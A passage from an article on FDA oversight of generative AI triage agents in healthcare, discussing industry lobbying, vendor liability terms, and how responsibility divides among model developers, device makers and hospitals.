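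Industry groups have emphasized flexibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned FDA that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the rules to account for clinician oversight and for how providers use the technology in complex clinical work. In an earlier letter, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) acknowledged that there were few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI after deployment. It asked FDA to avoid burdensome mandates and proposed partnerships among the agency, developers and healthcare organizations. CTA wrote before the provider groups made their request, but a partnership without a named responsible party is roughly what those groups want to avoid.

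Some vendors, including AWS, leave responsibility with providers in their own documents. Such terms can affect how a vendor and a hospital divide the cost of a claim, but the patient never agreed to them and can generally still sue both.

"Developer" can also mean two companies, one that trains the language model and another that builds it into a triage agent. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of letting model developers file confidential information for the agency to consult when it reviews devices. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the company selling the device would still have to demonstrate its safety and effectiveness independently. A small startup could then be responsible for a fault in a model it didn't train and can't inspect.

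FDA can require developers to test and monitor their devices, but it doesn't decide who compensates an injured patient, so hospitals could still lose in court even if the provider groups get the rules they want. Developers also can't control everything that makes an agent safe. Better testing of the language model wouldn't have corrected the outdated clinic hours at Rush, and a developer can't know whether a nurse is available when the agent transfers a call. It is fairly reasonable to hold the developer responsible for how the agent behaves within its settings, but the hospital chooses those settings and provides the staff who answer transferred calls.
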